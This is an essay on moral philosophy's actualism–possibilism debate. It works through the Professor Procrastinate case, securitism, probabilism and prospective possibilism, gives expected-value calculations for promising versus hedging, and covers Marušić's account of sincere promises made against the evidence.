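One such puzzle concerns acts that a person could do in better or worse ways. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone would get 5 units of pleasure from a Coke, 1 from drinking nothing and minus 10 from a Pepsi, and if she drank a soda, it would be a Pepsi. Omnists judge every option by its own results, so they say she ought to drink a Coke but that it would be wrong to drink a soda. Maximalists, including Portmore, judge only fully specified options in this way. Since she ought to drink a Coke, and drinking a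 Coke is drinking a soda, they conclude she ought to drink a soda.

For the bad-faith professor, accepting is like drinking a soda, and accepting with the intention of writing is like drinking a Coke. A maximalist can say she should accept without implying that every way of accepting would be good. But maximalism alone doesn't settle what the weak-willed professor should do, because possibilists and securitists can both be maximalists and still disagree about whether accepting and writing is one of her options.

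### Does securitism excuse too much?

Securitists avoid the charge of excusing bad faith, but the weak-willed professor still escapes a duty that a more conscientious colleague would have. Vessel objects that this makes morality far more demanding for virtuous people than for vicious ones, and that securitists fail to recognise vice in a wide range of cases. Portmore suggested that the first objection should refer to people who would freely and knowingly act morally, rather than to virtuous people. Vessel answers that virtuous people may just be those who generally act that way.

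Timmerman argued in 2015 that securitism, like actualism, requires terrible acts. Timmerman and Cohen (2016), in *Moral Obligations*, give the example of Gabi, who could use her $500 to save three lives tomorrow but would buy herself a games console instead. No intention she could form today would lead her to save them. Suppose the three people would die painlessly if she bought the console today and in agony if she bought it tomorrow. Securitism then implies that she ought to buy it today. Timmerman and Cohen argue that the same problem arises for anyone who recognises only one "ought" and bases it on what the agent can now control.

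According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea behind securitism is that an agent should treat the parts of her own future that she can't now secure as she would treat other people's future acts. If Gabi knew that a thief would take her money overnight, nobody would blame her for spending it today. The comparison works well as advice, because the three people will die either way, but less well as a defence of Gabi, since she is the one who would take the money.

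Cohen and Timmerman object that Portmore's version can lead to disaster, as possibilism can. General Ripper can press a button at 12:01 and again at 12:02. If he presses it both times, nothing happens. If he presses it neither time, an innocent man named Idris gets an electric shock. If he presses it only once, Idris gets the shock and the world ends. Ripper hates Idris so much that, whatever he intends at noon, he won't press the button at 12:02. If he had decent attitudes, he would press it both times. Portmore disregards impermissible attitudes, so his view implies that Ripper ought to press the button at 12:01, even though doing so would end the world.

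Because of Portmore's second condition, this objection applies only if Ripper has the capacity to stop hating Idris at once. Cohen and Timmerman doubt that people control their attitudes in that way, because changing a belief or desire usually requires doing something else first. They prefer the notion of intentional control, which an agent has over an act if she can now form intentions that would lead her to do it, given her actual beliefs and desires. On this account, Ripper ought not to press the button.

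The difference matters for a professor who would write the review if she stopped resenting the student. On Portmore's account, she ought to accept if she could drop the resentment now, whereas on Cohen and Timmerman's she ought to decline. Their account is better for deciding whether to promise, because the student will rely on the professor as she is.

### Obligations that change with time

Securitists face another difficulty because what an agent can secure changes over time. Jacob Ross illustrated this in 2012 with Sally, a woman of excellent character whom Satanists are about to kidnap and corrupt. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, five years from now Sally will be able to kill nobody, one person or two people. Nothing she can intend today would ensure that she kills nobody, but she could ensure that she kills only one. On Portmore's view, it seems that, as of today,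 she ought to kill one person in five years. But when the time comes, she will be able to kill nobody, and she ought then to do that.

Ross's solution requires agents to satisfy a rule at every moment from now on. Under this rule, an agent must do an act if every best course she can secure at a given moment includes it, and if whether she does it doesn't depend on what she intends after that moment. On the day itself, Sally can secure killing nobody, so the rule requires that of her. Because the rule covers future moments, she already has this obligation today.

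Cohen and Timmerman reply that the rule also applies today, when the best Sally can secure is one killing, so Ross also seems committed to an obligation to kill. But the rule requires the killing only if it doesn't depend on what Sally intends after today, and it does seem to depend on that, since she could still refrain on the day by intending to. Cohen and Timmerman interpret the rule this way in their own Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry and find no obligation to kill, so Ross's view appears to survive the objection. A securitist might still object that Ross concedes too much to possibilism, because nothing Sally can do today would ensure that she kills nobody.

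The problem also arises in less shocking cases. Cohen and Timmerman imagine that if Alice, the wedding guest, went to the wedding, she would get drunk, and the result would be worth minus 20. If she stayed home, she could do research, worth 15, but would play video games, worth 5. The best life she can secure in advance includes playing the games, so a securitist says beforehand that she ought to play them. Once she is at home, she can secure the research, so the securitist says she ought to do that instead. Her obligation has reversed although she has done nothing wrong. Cohen and Timmerman add that if Alice is rational and foresees the reversal, she can't decide in advance to play the games, so securitists are telling her to do something she can't do. Cohen and Timmerman acknowledge that securitists may regard the reversal as a minor oddity.

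Whether the agent can now make sure of success matters little to the choice about promising. Ross, Portmore and Goldman all say the weak-willed professor should decline today, since she can't secure anything better and declining doesn't depend on what she intends later.

### Two kinds of "ought"

Timmerman and Cohen conclude that we need two kinds of "ought". In their main example, Evil Professor Smith is asked to review a student's paper and would plagiarise it whether or not she agreed. If she accepted, she would also murder the student to hide the theft, and if she declined, she would talk the student into quitting philosophy. Smith had better decline, but it would be odd to say that she does everything she ought to when she declines, steals the paper and ends the student's career, since she could have reviewed the paper and stolen nothing.

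Timmerman and Cohen offer two theories, which they call forms of hybridism. On Single Obligation Hybridism, Smith's only moral obligation is the possibilist one, to accept and review the paper. What she should do now depends instead on a separate practical "ought", by which she should do the least bad of the things under her intentional control and so minimise her wrongdoing. If accepting and reviewing isn't under her control, she has most practical reason to decline.

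On Dual Obligations Hybridism, Smith has two kinds of moral obligation. One depends on her actual character and guides her choice when the two conflict. The other depends on the character she would have had if she had always met obligations of the first kind. If that character would have enabled her to make sure now that she writes the review, she has an obligation of the second kind to accept and write it.

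The two theories differ over a version of Smith who comes into existence as an adult with a rotten character. On the dual theory, she has no obligation to accept and review the paper, because she has no past in which she could have become better. On the single theory, she has one. Timmerman and Cohen leave open which theory to choose.

Under both theories, the weak-willed professor should decline, though she may be falling short when she does. Single Obligation Hybridism comes close to a possibilism that includes conditional obligations, but a possibilist can recommend declining only on the condition that the review won't get written, while Timmerman and Cohen say outright that she has most practical reason to decline.

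### When failure is not a choice

All of these theories concern people who fail because of what they later choose. PhilPapers defines an agent's possible courses of action in this debate as those she would carry out if her intentions followed some available schedule. Gifre would eat the whole bag of cookies, but he can eat just one in this sense, because he would stop after the first if he decided to. He fails because he won't decide to stop.

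Suppose instead that the professor will spend next week in hospital with appendicitis. Nothing she intends, now or later, would get the review written, so even a possibilist has to remove writing it from her options. Declining is then the best thing she can do. Vessel, who is a possibilist, agrees that if Procrastinate couldn't change the fact that he won't write, it would follow that he ought to decline. The inference fails in the usual story because he could write and simply won't.

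Random failure is harder to classify. A conscientious professor might get migraines that make work impossible in one week out of five, with no warning and no way to prevent them. If there is already a fact about whether she will have one next week, actualists and possibilists agree about what she objectively ought to do. Both say she ought to accept if she will be well, because she would write the review, and decline if she will be ill, because she can't write it.

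If there is no such fact yet, a possibilist can say that "accept and succeed" was never among the professor's options. She can accept and try, but trying leads to a review in some cases and to nothing in others. An actualist can describe accepting in the same way. Timmerman and Swenson suggest that anyone who doubts that there are facts about what an agent would do can match each act with a range of possible outcomes and their probabilities. Similarly, Zimmerman has defended a version of possibilism that ranks the acts an agent can intentionally perform by their expected value. Since the professor's later choices add nothing to the risk, both camps are evaluating the same gamble.

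This convergence has to be reconciled with a remark in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that ignorance, a lack of dexterity or an inability to understand some future act can also be the reason an agent would fail. This remark suggests that actualists and possibilists could still disagree when the agent doesn't choose to fail.

Lack of skill mostly fits the convergence. Suppose a pianist agrees to play a piece that is too fast for her. She could press any of the keys, but her fingers would slip whatever she intended, so no schedule of intentions leads to a good performance. If she sometimes manages the piece, she is in the same position as the professor with migraines. Similarly, when Timmerman and Cohen ask what an agent's obligations would be if she had a better character, they leave her skills and capacities as they are.

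Ignorance is a real exception. Suppose a student asks the professor to open an encrypted file whose password nobody knows. The professor could press the right keys in the right order, and if she intended to press exactly those keys, the file would open. A possibilist about objective obligation therefore seems committed to saying that she ought to agree and type the password. Opening the file seems to be securable even on Portmore's definition. An actualist of Goldman's 1976 kind says that she ought to decline, because she would type the wrong thing. But both camps can agree that she subjectively ought to decline, given her evidence, because she doesn't know which keys to press.

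A future act that an agent cannot now understand may or may not be among her options. If the professor agrees to comment on a proof that she could learn to follow but won't bother to, her failure is a choice, and actualists and possibilists still disagree about whether she should agree. If she could never follow the proof, commenting well was not among her options.

Forgetting falls between choice and accident. A professor who forgets the review next week doesn't decide against it, but nothing would stop her from writing it if it came to mind. If it won't come to mind without a reminder, then no schedule of intentions available to her leads to a written review unless she sets one. So a possibilist can insist that she accept and set the reminder, just as an actualist would. A possibilist couldn't insist on the evening phone calls for a professor who merely lacked resolve, because she could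 write the review without them.

A professor's record may not show why she fails. If she has failed to write three of her last ten reviews, she may have been ill each time, or she may have gone sailing. Actualists and possibilists can weigh the risk of a fourth failure in the same way if the cause was illness. But if she went sailing, a possibilist will still say that she ought to accept the next review, because she could write it instead of sailing.

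## What if failure is likely but not certain?

A real professor can only estimate from her record whether she would write the review. If she never wrote three of her last ten reviews, her failure rate is 30%. Whether she should accept then depends on her chance of success and how far apart the three outcomes are in value.

### The assumption behind "would"

Actualists say the professor should decline because she would not write the review if she accepted. This presupposes that when the student asks, there is already a fact about what the professor would freely do next week, an assumption called counterfactual determinism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writers on both sides assume it mainly to keep the examples simple, and the debate doesn't depend on it.

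Timmerman and Swenson suggest replacing "would" with probabilities. Actualists and possibilists can still disagree about whether the professor's likely misconduct should count, but an actualist's advice may change. If the professor has a 70% chance of writing the review, accepting is worth 70 on average, compared with 40 for declining.

### Probabilism

In *Probabilism*, Cohen and Timmerman argue that the assumption is false. They think that if a person's act next week is free, there can be no fact today about whether she will do it, or would do it in some situation. On their view, there are only probabilities, and these determine what she ought to do.

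Cohen and Timmerman's main example is Stella, who is supposed to give a patient named Bob two injections. Both together would cure him, the first alone would harm him, and with neither he would stay ill. In the standard version, Stella would freely withhold the second injection if she gave the first. Cohen and Timmerman then vary the stakes. In one version, the first injection alone would kill Bob. Curing him is worth 10, leaving him ill is worth 0, and killing him is worth minus 10,000. It seems that Stella should give neither injection, as actualists say. In another version, Bob's illness will kill him tomorrow unless Stella cures him, so giving neither is worth minus 9,999. It then seems that she should start the treatment, as possibilists say, since Bob has almost nothing to lose. Neither theory gives the intuitive answer in both versions.

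Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that Stella would give the second injection after the first. To find the expected value of starting, we multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results:

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10,000) = −8,999

This is much worse than 0, so Stella should give neither injection in the first version. But it is better than minus 9,999, so she should start in the second. Because the stakes differ, she should start in the first version only if her chance of finishing is above about 99.9%, while in the second a chance of one in ten thousand is enough.

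Probabilism is the view that an agent ought to make whichever decision now open to her has the highest expected value. The values can include anything that bears on what she ought to do, so the theory doesn't assume that only consequences matter. Cohen and Timmerman leave the probability that she will make the decision out of this calculation. So Stella should consider what is likely to follow if she starts, but not how likely she is to start. The professor should likewise compare the expected value of deciding to accept with that of deciding to decline.

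### Does freedom require an open future?

The argument for probabilism begins with the philosopher Helen Steward's idea that acting freely means settling a question that nothing has settled before. If it is up to the professor whether she writes the review next week, that question must stay open until then. Cohen and Timmerman add that a question is settled only when it has an answer that can't change. They conclude that "she writes it next week" and "she does not write it next week" are both false today, because each implies that the future has already taken one particular course. One of them will become true next week. Cohen also defends this view in *Freedom and the Open Future*.

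Cohen and Timmerman resolve the apparent contradiction in calling both statements false by distinguishing "she does not write it" from "it is not the case that she writes it". Only the second is the negation of "she writes it", and it leaves open what she will do.

Cohen and Timmerman also argue that nothing could make it true today that the professor would freely fail if she accepted. The future can't make it true, because on their view the future doesn't exist yet. The laws of nature could make it true only by guaranteeing her failure, and then she wouldn't fail freely. Cohen and Timmerman reject the view of some philosophers of religion, known as Molinists, that such statements can be true without anything making them so.

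They also offer an argument modelled on a well-known argument that free will is incompatible with determinism. Suppose it is already true that the professor will fail. That truth is part of a complete description of the present, and nobody can now change the present. So nobody can now prevent her failure, and she will not fail freely.

An opponent can reply that this truth is not really about the present, since it holds today only because of what the professor will do next week. If she were going to write the review, a different statement would have been true today. She may therefore have a kind of control over it that she lacks over today's weather. Defenders of the argument need a reason to treat the two alike, and people who believe that the future is as real as the present will not easily accept one. Cohen and Timmerman acknowledge that their view requires both determinism and that view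 of time to be false.

Cohen and Timmerman note that some defenders of free will, including Lara Buchak and Leigh Vicens, deny that free acts have objective probabilities. If they are right, there is no objective probability of the professor writing the review to use in the calculation. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and Betting* discusses the charge that people who believe in an open future can't properly assess their reasons for acting. The reasoning may be that if "she will write it" is certainly false today, nobody should bet on it at any odds. Cohen and Timmerman can answer that "there is a 70% chance that she will write it" is a claim about present conditions and the laws of nature, so it can be true today even though the outright prediction is false.

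Probabilism handles the stakes better than either of the older theories. Its most serious weakness is that, like actualism, it seems to excuse unreliable people. Cohen and Timmerman answer this complaint about actualism by redescribing the original cases. If it were really certain that Stella would withhold the second injection, she wouldn't be free to give it, so she could have no duty to give both. But this answer doesn't cover the cases with a 10% chance, because there Stella can give both injections. In the first version, probabilism implies that she should give neither, only because she would probably do wrong later. A more conscientious doctor would have to start the treatment.

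### Prospective possibilism

A professor who wants advice has to act on her evidence whether or not the future is open, so she doesn't need to settle that question. *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation* (Zimmerman, 2007) argues that her obligations themselves depend on that evidence.

Zimmerman adapts a case from Frank Jackson. A doctor is driving to a patient who needs help. Route A takes 30 minutes. One of routes B and C takes 25 minutes and the other takes two hours, but she doesn't know which is which. In fact B is the fast one. Zimmerman thinks she ought to take A, unless the five minutes would make a drastic difference, because either of the others would expose the patient to a serious and avoidable risk. She ought to take A even though she knows it is not the fastest route, so the act someone ought to choose is not always the one that would turn out best, or even the one most likely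 to turn out best.

In *Prospective possibilism*, a chapter of *Living with Uncertainty*, Zimmerman (2008) applies this idea to the dispute between actualists and possibilists. According to the review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he holds that an agent ought to do something if and only if she can do it, she can refrain from it, and for every complete course of action open to her that leaves it out, there is a prospectively better one that includes it. A course is prospectively better, roughly, if it has the higher expected value on the agent's evidence. As Smith explains in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, the probabilities are the degrees of belief that the agent's evidence justifies, not objective chances like those in probabilism.

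Zimmerman doesn't always recommend the act with the highest expected value. The review of *Living with Uncertainty* lists three complications: some outcomes may be so good or bad that they outweigh everything else, however unlikely they are; consistency sometimes requires a person to act against expected value; and two equal estimates may rest on evidence of unequal quality. In a later book, *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, he says that an agent ought to choose her "best bet". According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this is often but not always the act with the greatest expected value.

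The professor's ten old reviews are a small sample, and someone whose real success rate was 50% or 85% could easily have written seven of them. Developers can test an AI system on thousands of tasks, but she has no comparable record. It is also unclear what evidence she has if she has never counted how many reviews she wrote. Zimmerman says that obligations depend on "available" evidence but admits that he can say little about what makes evidence available.

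Prospective possibilism is still a form of possibilism. The risk of illness lowers the expected value of accepting and writing the review, but the risk that the professor will choose to go sailing doesn't, because a course on which she goes sailing is a different course. Zimmerman's view would be hard to tell apart from actualism if it counted that second risk, as the review of *Living with Uncertainty* might suggest when it says that he evaluates courses by how likely they are to happen. Counting it would also fit poorly with a definition that compares everything the agent can do.

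### How likely must success be?

Let p be the chance that the professor writes the review if she accepts. Accepting is worth 100 if she succeeds and 0 if she fails, so its expected value is 100p. Declining is worth 40, so she should accept if p is above 0.4.

This calculation doesn't count the broken promise. Suppose that breaking it costs a further 60, so that failure is worth minus 60. The expected value of promising is now:

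100p − 60(1 − p) = 160p − 60

This is greater than 40 only if p is above 0.625, so a professor who writes seven reviews out of ten should still promise, but one who writes six should decline.

She could also hedge. Suppose she tells the student that she will try but may not manage it, and the student lines up a second reader. Arranging this backup costs 5. If the professor writes the review, the result is worth 95. If she doesn't, the student uses the second reader's comments, and the result is worth 35. The professor breaks no promise in either case, because she never promised a review. The expected value of hedging is:

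95p + 35(1 − p) = 35 + 60p

Hedging beats declining if 60p > 5, so p need only be above about 0.083. A plain promise beats hedging if 160p − 60 > 35 + 60p, or 100p > 95, so p must be above 0.95.

| Chance of success | Decline | Promise | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | −52 | 38 |
| 0.3 | 40 | −12 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 65 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 52 | 77 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 84 | 89 |
| 0.97 | 40 | 95.2 | 93.2 |

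Hedging does so well because the backup subtracts only 5, while a plain promise risks a loss of 100. If the professor makes a plain promise and fails, the student loses the 40 that a second reader would have secured, and the broken promise subtracts another 60. A plain promise is therefore better only if the chance of failure is below 5%. The value of a first-rate job offer doesn't affect this comparison, since the student gets the same benefit from a good review either way.

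If arranging the backup reduced the value of the outcome by 20 instead of 5, a plain promise would beat hedging when p was above 0.8, and hedging would beat declining only when p was above one third. The harm of breaking the promise matters less than one might expect. Even if there were none, and the backup's reduction were still 5, the professor should hedge unless p was above 0.875.

Hedging resembles route A in Jackson's case in that it is never the best of the three options in hindsight. If the professor was going to write the review, a plain promise would have been better (worth 100 instead of 95), and if she wasn't, declining would have been better (40 instead of 35). Hedging is therefore worth considering only when she doesn't know whether she would write it, which may be one reason why it is largely missing from a debate that stipulates what the agent would do.

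### Which failures count?

Probabilists, prospective possibilists and actualists who work with probabilities can all use this arithmetic, but they won't all use the same p. Suppose the professor has written only four of her last ten reviews. She missed one because she was ill and five because she went sailing. A probabilist will put p at about 0.4, which makes promising worth 4, declining 40 and hedging 59. A prospective possibilist will count only the illness and put p at about 0.9, which makes promising worth 84, declining 40 and hedging 89.

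The actualist and the possibilist disagree about whether a plain promise is better than declining, but both recommend hedging. If the professor were never ill, they would disagree about hedging too. The possibilist would then put p at 1 and tell her to make a plain promise, since she could do the work and the student wouldn't need to find a second reader.

### Promising can change the odds

The table assumes that the professor is equally likely to write the review whether she promises or hedges, which may be false. A promise gives her an extra reason to do the work, and the thought of letting the student down may motivate her. A hedge may make her less likely to write the review, since she knows that someone else is available.

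Suppose she has a 90% chance of writing the review after a plain promise but only an 80% chance after a hedge. Promising is then worth 84 and hedging 83, so hedging is no longer better. Her record may not show this difference. If she promised to write each of her ten earlier reviews, the record shows how often she writes a review after promising but gives little evidence of how often she would write one after a hedge.

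Promising can raise p, but not always by enough to justify the promise. A plain promise that raised her chance of writing the review from 0.3 to 0.5 would be worth 20, still less than declining. She should base her decision on the chance she would have after promising, and estimate that chance from what happened after earlier promises. A feeling of resolve is weak evidence if she felt the same way before the reviews she never wrote.

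If the student takes "I'll try" as a yes and arranges no backup, hedging is worth only 100p and beats declining only if p is above 0.4. The case for hedging also depends on a second reader being available at short notice and being as useful as the one the student would have found after a refusal.

### Many promises at once

Someone who makes many promises can have a small chance of breaking each one but a large chance of breaking at least one. Suppose the professor makes 20 promises and has a 95% chance of keeping each, independently of the others. Her chance of keeping them all is 0.95^20, or about 36%, and on average she would break one. To have a 95% chance of keeping all 20, she would need about a 99.7% chance of keeping each.

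Whether this matters depends on what she has promised. If 20 students each want one review, each promise can be worth making even though she will probably let somebody down. But if one student needs 20 chapters checked and the work is useless unless she checks them all, she should judge that promise by her chance of finishing the whole job. That chance is 36%, which is below even the 0.4 threshold, which doesn't count the broken promise itself.

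Failures are often connected. Suppose the professor's only risk is a 5% chance of an illness that would stop all her work for the term. She still has a 95% chance of keeping each promise, and the average number of broken promises is still one. But now she has a 95% chance of keeping all 20 and a 5% chance of breaking every one.

The kind of backup that is useful depends on whether the failures are independent. If they are, there is only about a 2% chance that the professor will break more than three promises, so three spare readers would nearly always be enough. If one illness would make her break every promise, three spare readers would leave 17 students without comments. A backup also has to be independent of the professor, because a colleague who catches the same flu can't fill in for her.

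Uncertainty about her own reliability has a similar effect. Suppose she is equally likely to be someone who keeps every promise or someone who keeps 90% of them. Her chance of keeping any one promise is 95%, as before, but her chance of keeping all 20 is about 56%, because she may be perfectly reliable. A failure would be evidence that she isn't, and should lower her confidence about the rest.

Promises can also compete for time. Suppose the professor has already promised ten reviews and has a 95% chance of writing each. An eleventh promise would lower her chance to 91% for every review, including the new one. On its own, the new promise is worth 85.6, which is 45.6 more than declining. But each of the ten earlier promises would lose 6.4 in expected value, or 64 in total. She should therefore decline, even though 91% is far above the threshold of 62.5%, because that threshold doesn't include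 the effect of a new promise on earlier ones.

### What the calculation leaves out

Expected value treats a large loss to one person as equivalent to many small losses spread over many people. Mason, in *Objectivism and Prospectivism about Rightness*, suggests that this may be wrong when risks fall disproportionately on one person or group. It may then be better to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the professor's case, nearly all the risk falls on the student. The worst outcome is worth 40 if she declines, 35 if she hedges and minus 60 if she promises. By this rule she should decline, though hedging is only slightly worse.

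The values in the table are also the professor's estimates, even though the student's career is at risk. A student with no savings might value a secure second-rate offer at 80, and a plain promise would then be better than declining only if p were above 0.875. If the professor reveals her record, the student can decide for herself whether to take the risk.

Another omission is that promises are owed to someone. Zimmerman gives the example of a borrowed book that he has promised to return by Friday. He argues that he is obliged to do whatever gives him the best prospect of returning it on time, and that the lender has a right to exactly that. If he sends the book by the service that his evidence favours and it gets lost, he has respected her right, although he may have to send a replacement once he finds out. If he carelessly uses a worse service, he has wronged her even if the book arrives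 on time. Similarly, a doctor who tosses a coin between routes B and C wrongs her patient even if she takes the fast one.

If Zimmerman is right, the calculation counts the loss of 60 in the wrong cases. It counts the loss whenever the review doesn't get written, even if the professor did everything she could and then fell ill, but not when she neglects the paper for weeks and finishes the review by luck. Many people think, however, that a promise to return a book is a promise that the book will arrive, and that the lender's complaint depends at least partly on whether it does. On either view, the student has a claim against the professor that benefits to other people can't satisfy.

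Honesty raises a similar problem. Suppose that the professor has a 70% chance of writing the review, and that hearing this would upset the student enough to reduce the value of hedging from 77 to 47. A plain promise, at 52, would then have the highest expected value. To maximize expected value, the professor would have to let the student believe that the review was assured, because the truth would upset her. One could lower the value of the promise because it misleads her, but a large enough benefit would always outweigh that reduction. If the student is entitled to know how likely the professor is to fail, the professor must rule out options that mislead her about this before comparing expected values.

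## Can a promise be sincere when the evidence predicts failure?

A professor who gives herself a 70% chance of writing the review, but says "I'll write it, I promise", seems to be telling the student something she doesn't believe. If she talks herself into believing it, she believes more than her record supports. But Marušić (2013), in *Promising against the Evidence*, argues that people who promise difficult things can sometimes be sincere, rational and responsible, even when their evidence shows a significant chance of failure.

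### Irrational or insincere

Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, introduces the problem with a smoker who decides to quit. He throws away his cigarettes, tells his family that he won't smoke any more and moves his dinner reservation to the non-smoking section. He has also read in a medical journal that most ex-smokers try several times, often eight to ten, before they quit for good. He has average willpower and no special incentive. His doctor, who knows all this, should think it likely that he will smoke again. The smoker knows no more than the doctor, so it seems he should think so too. But then he can't sincerely tell his family that he won't smoke, and he has little reason to change the reservation.

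The problem is worse when someone else will rely on the answer. *Promising to Try* (D'Cruz and Kalef 2015) discusses a case of Marušić's in which a woman's partner is leaving to fight in a war, and she is considering whether to promise to wait for him. She knows that people tend to break such promises. If she believes that she will wait, she goes against her evidence, and if she doesn't believe it, her promise seems insincere. Either way she may mislead her partner, so the promise also looks irresponsible.

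Two principles produce the dilemma. One is that people shouldn't believe something if they have evidence that it is likely to be false. The other is that a promise is sincere only if the promisor believes that she will keep it. Marušić uses "likely" in a sense in which something can be likely even if its chance is below 50%. If a train has a 66% chance of being on time, someone who flatly believes that it will be on time is going beyond the evidence. So the professor faces the dilemma even though she will probably write the review.

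The principle about sincerity is the more controversial of the two, since many philosophers think a promisor need only intend to keep her word to be sincere. Marušić defends it by comparing promises with assertions. "I promise to wait" and "I will wait, I promise" are two ways of making the same promise. The second includes the assertion "I will wait", and nobody can sincerely assert what she doesn't believe.

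### Ways out that Marušić rejects

Marušić rejects the suggestion that a high degree of confidence is enough for sincerity. He argues that someone who is 66% confident that a friend's train will be on time can't sincerely say "my friend will be on time", and that a promise surely requires at least as much as an assertion does.

Philosophers who think that intention is enough can say that the woman fully intends to wait but doubts that she will. Marušić answers that people express an intention by saying "I will". To express both her intention and her doubts, she would have to say something like "I will wait, and it's likely that I won't". Keeping quiet about the doubts wouldn't remove the conflict. However, nobody finds "I intend to wait, but I may fail" absurd. Marušić suggests that "I intend" expresses less than a full intention in that sentence. This is the weakest part of his case, because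 someone who trains every day for a race she may not finish seems to intend to finish it as fully as anyone could.

Another proposal relies on what Elizabeth Anscombe called practical knowledge. A customer who decides to have an espresso knows that she will have one because she has decided to, and doesn't need to study her past orders. Perhaps the woman can know that she will wait in the same way. But evidence can undermine this kind of knowledge, just as someone who has done a long calculation correctly no longer knows the answer once she has good evidence that she made a mistake. If the woman has good evidence that she may not wait, she doesn't know that she will.

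Planning as if one will succeed doesn't make a promise sincere, either. A host may set a place for a friend who probably can't come, but he can't sincerely promise his son that she will be there. Marušić also rejects promising only to try, because he thinks such a promise is either as hard to keep as the full one or too weak to be a real commitment.

The remaining answer is evidentialism about promising, the view that it is irresponsible to promise something when the evidence shows a significant chance that one won't do it. Marušić finds it the most plausible of the rival answers at first sight, but raises three objections. First, it would forbid too many important promises, such as promises to stay faithful or to look after one's parents when they are old. Second, it gives no guidance to people who have already made such a promise, just as advice not to walk into a minefield doesn't help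 someone already standing in one, who may do best to stay put. Third, it mistakenly uses evidence about what will happen to settle a question about what to do.

The minefield objection has little force for the professor, who is still deciding whether to promise. An evidentialist can also answer the last objection by saying that a poor chance of success rules out a promise the way a small budget rules out a purchase, by limiting what one can responsibly order without determining what is worth buying. The objection that evidentialism forbids too much is harder to answer. Its strength depends on how often people who make such promises lack good evidence that they will keep them.

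### Marušić's solution

Marušić gives up the principle that people should never believe what their evidence shows to be likely false. His argument has five steps:

1. There are two ways to answer the question "will I do it?". I can predict what I will do from the evidence, or I can decide what to do in light of my reasons for doing it.
2. If doing it is up to me, I should answer the question by deciding.
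3. Something is up to me if and only if the only way I could fail to do it is by ceasing to try. Quitting smoking is up to the smoker, because he fails only if he lights a cigarette. Getting into Yale Law School isn't up to an applicant, who can do her best and still lose to stronger candidates.
4. An act can therefore be up to me even though I may well fail to do it. Temptation makes failure likely, but someone who gives in to it has still chosen to do so.
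5. If my reasons make it rational to promise the act sincerely, and sincerity requires me to believe that I will do it, then it is rational for me to believe that I will do it.

Evidentialists accept the last step's link between promising and believing, but they reason from what the woman may believe about her future to the conclusion that she may not promise to wait. Marušić starts from her reasons for promising and concludes that she may believe that she will wait.

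The argument doesn't allow wishful thinking about things that aren't up to the believer. A person may not believe that God exists, or that her lottery ticket will win, just because it would be good if it were true. To show that people can control some of their beliefs, Marušić borrows an example from Richard Feldman. If Feldman were offered a raise for believing, thirty seconds from now, that his office lights were on, he could form the belief by turning them on. Marušić thinks that people can similarly form beliefs about their own future acts by deciding to act. But once Feldman has flipped the switch, he has excellent evidence that the lights are on. The smoker's decision to quit doesn't give him comparable evidence that he will, so the example doesn't show that he can rationally believe it.

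Marušić thinks people should still take their evidence into account. In an interview with Marshall, published as *evidence agency and bad faith*, he imagines someone who wants to run a marathon that assigns places by lottery. She has an 80% chance of getting a place and, if she gets one, an 80% chance of running. She can decide to run on condition that she gets a place, but she can't sensibly decide to run on condition that she runs. So she should treat the lottery figure as a forecast and plan for the possibility of losing. She should treat the running figure as evidence of how difficult running will be, and use it to decide whether the race is worth the effort and how hard to train.

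Marušić thinks she would be guilty of something close to bad faith if she treated her own running as something to forecast. Bad faith is Jean-Paul Sartre's term for the self-deception by which people deny their own freedom. A smoker who predicts "I'll probably start again" treats his own choice as something that will happen to him. The opposite mistake is also bad faith. Sartre's example is a gambler who thinks yesterday's decision to stop has settled the matter, when he has to keep to it again today.

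The promisee can't decide what the promisor will do, so she needs a different reason to believe the promise. Marušić says that she can take the promisor at her word instead of treating the promise as more evidence. She should do this only if the promisor is trustworthy. But it is hard to see how a student could find out whether the professor is trustworthy about reviews without asking what happened to the earlier ones, and the answer is evidence about how likely the professor is to write this one.

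### Marušić on Professor Procrastinate

Marušić applies his view to a modified version of the Professor Procrastinate case. D'Cruz and Kalef note that his professor has evidence that she may not write the review, while Jackson and Pargetter's professor would in fact not write it. Marušić is therefore not recommending a promise that is certain to be broken. D'Cruz and Kalef add that neither they nor Marušić mean to take a side on actualism.

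According to D'Cruz and Kalef, Marušić thinks the professor could responsibly promise the review if she took her record seriously in planning how to write it, and came to believe through that planning that she would. Her plan has to make it "credible" that she will succeed, but it doesn't have to outweigh her record. If someone called her irresponsible, she could defend herself by pointing to the review's importance.

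Suppose she plans to block the internet on her computer and send a colleague a page every evening. If these measures work, her old record no longer reflects her chances, and she may not be promising against the evidence. If they make no difference, it is unclear why they should make her promise credible. Marušić and the evidentialists disagree only about cases in between, such as a plan that raises her chance of success from 30% to 60%.

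A further difficulty is explaining why she should adopt the plan if she may consider only how much effort the review will take. She might dislike the nightly emails, think that finishing is up to her, and reasonably decide to rely on willpower. She needs the plan because she will probably fail without it. Marušić could allow her to make this prediction when choosing her methods. But if it isn't bad faith to predict failure when choosing how to write the review, it is hard to see why it should be bad faith when deciding whether to promise one.

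### Reasons to strive and reasons to invite reliance

D'Cruz and Kalef object that Marušić's standard for the professor is too low. On their account, a person only has to make a serious attempt at something to strive for it. To intend it, she must also believe that she has a good chance of succeeding. When she promises it, she communicates a confident form of that belief to someone who will rely on her. The importance of the review is a good reason for the professor to strive to write it, but it doesn't entitle her to invite the student to rely on her. A student who makes no other arrangements and then learns about the professor's record can rebuke her for having promised at all.

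D'Cruz and Kalef don't object to ambitious private resolutions. If the woman whose partner is going to war is only deciding whether to wait, she may do well not to think about the statistics, which could weaken her resolve. But once she considers promising, her partner's plans are at stake too, and she has to take the chance of failure into account.

This objection is very strong in the professor's case, where the student loses a second-rate job offer by relying on her. It is weaker in the wartime case if both partners know how such promises usually turn out. The man receiving the promise then isn't misled about the odds, and he may want his partner's commitment more than a reliable forecast. D'Cruz and Kalef answer that she can commit to trying her utmost without assuring him that she will succeed.

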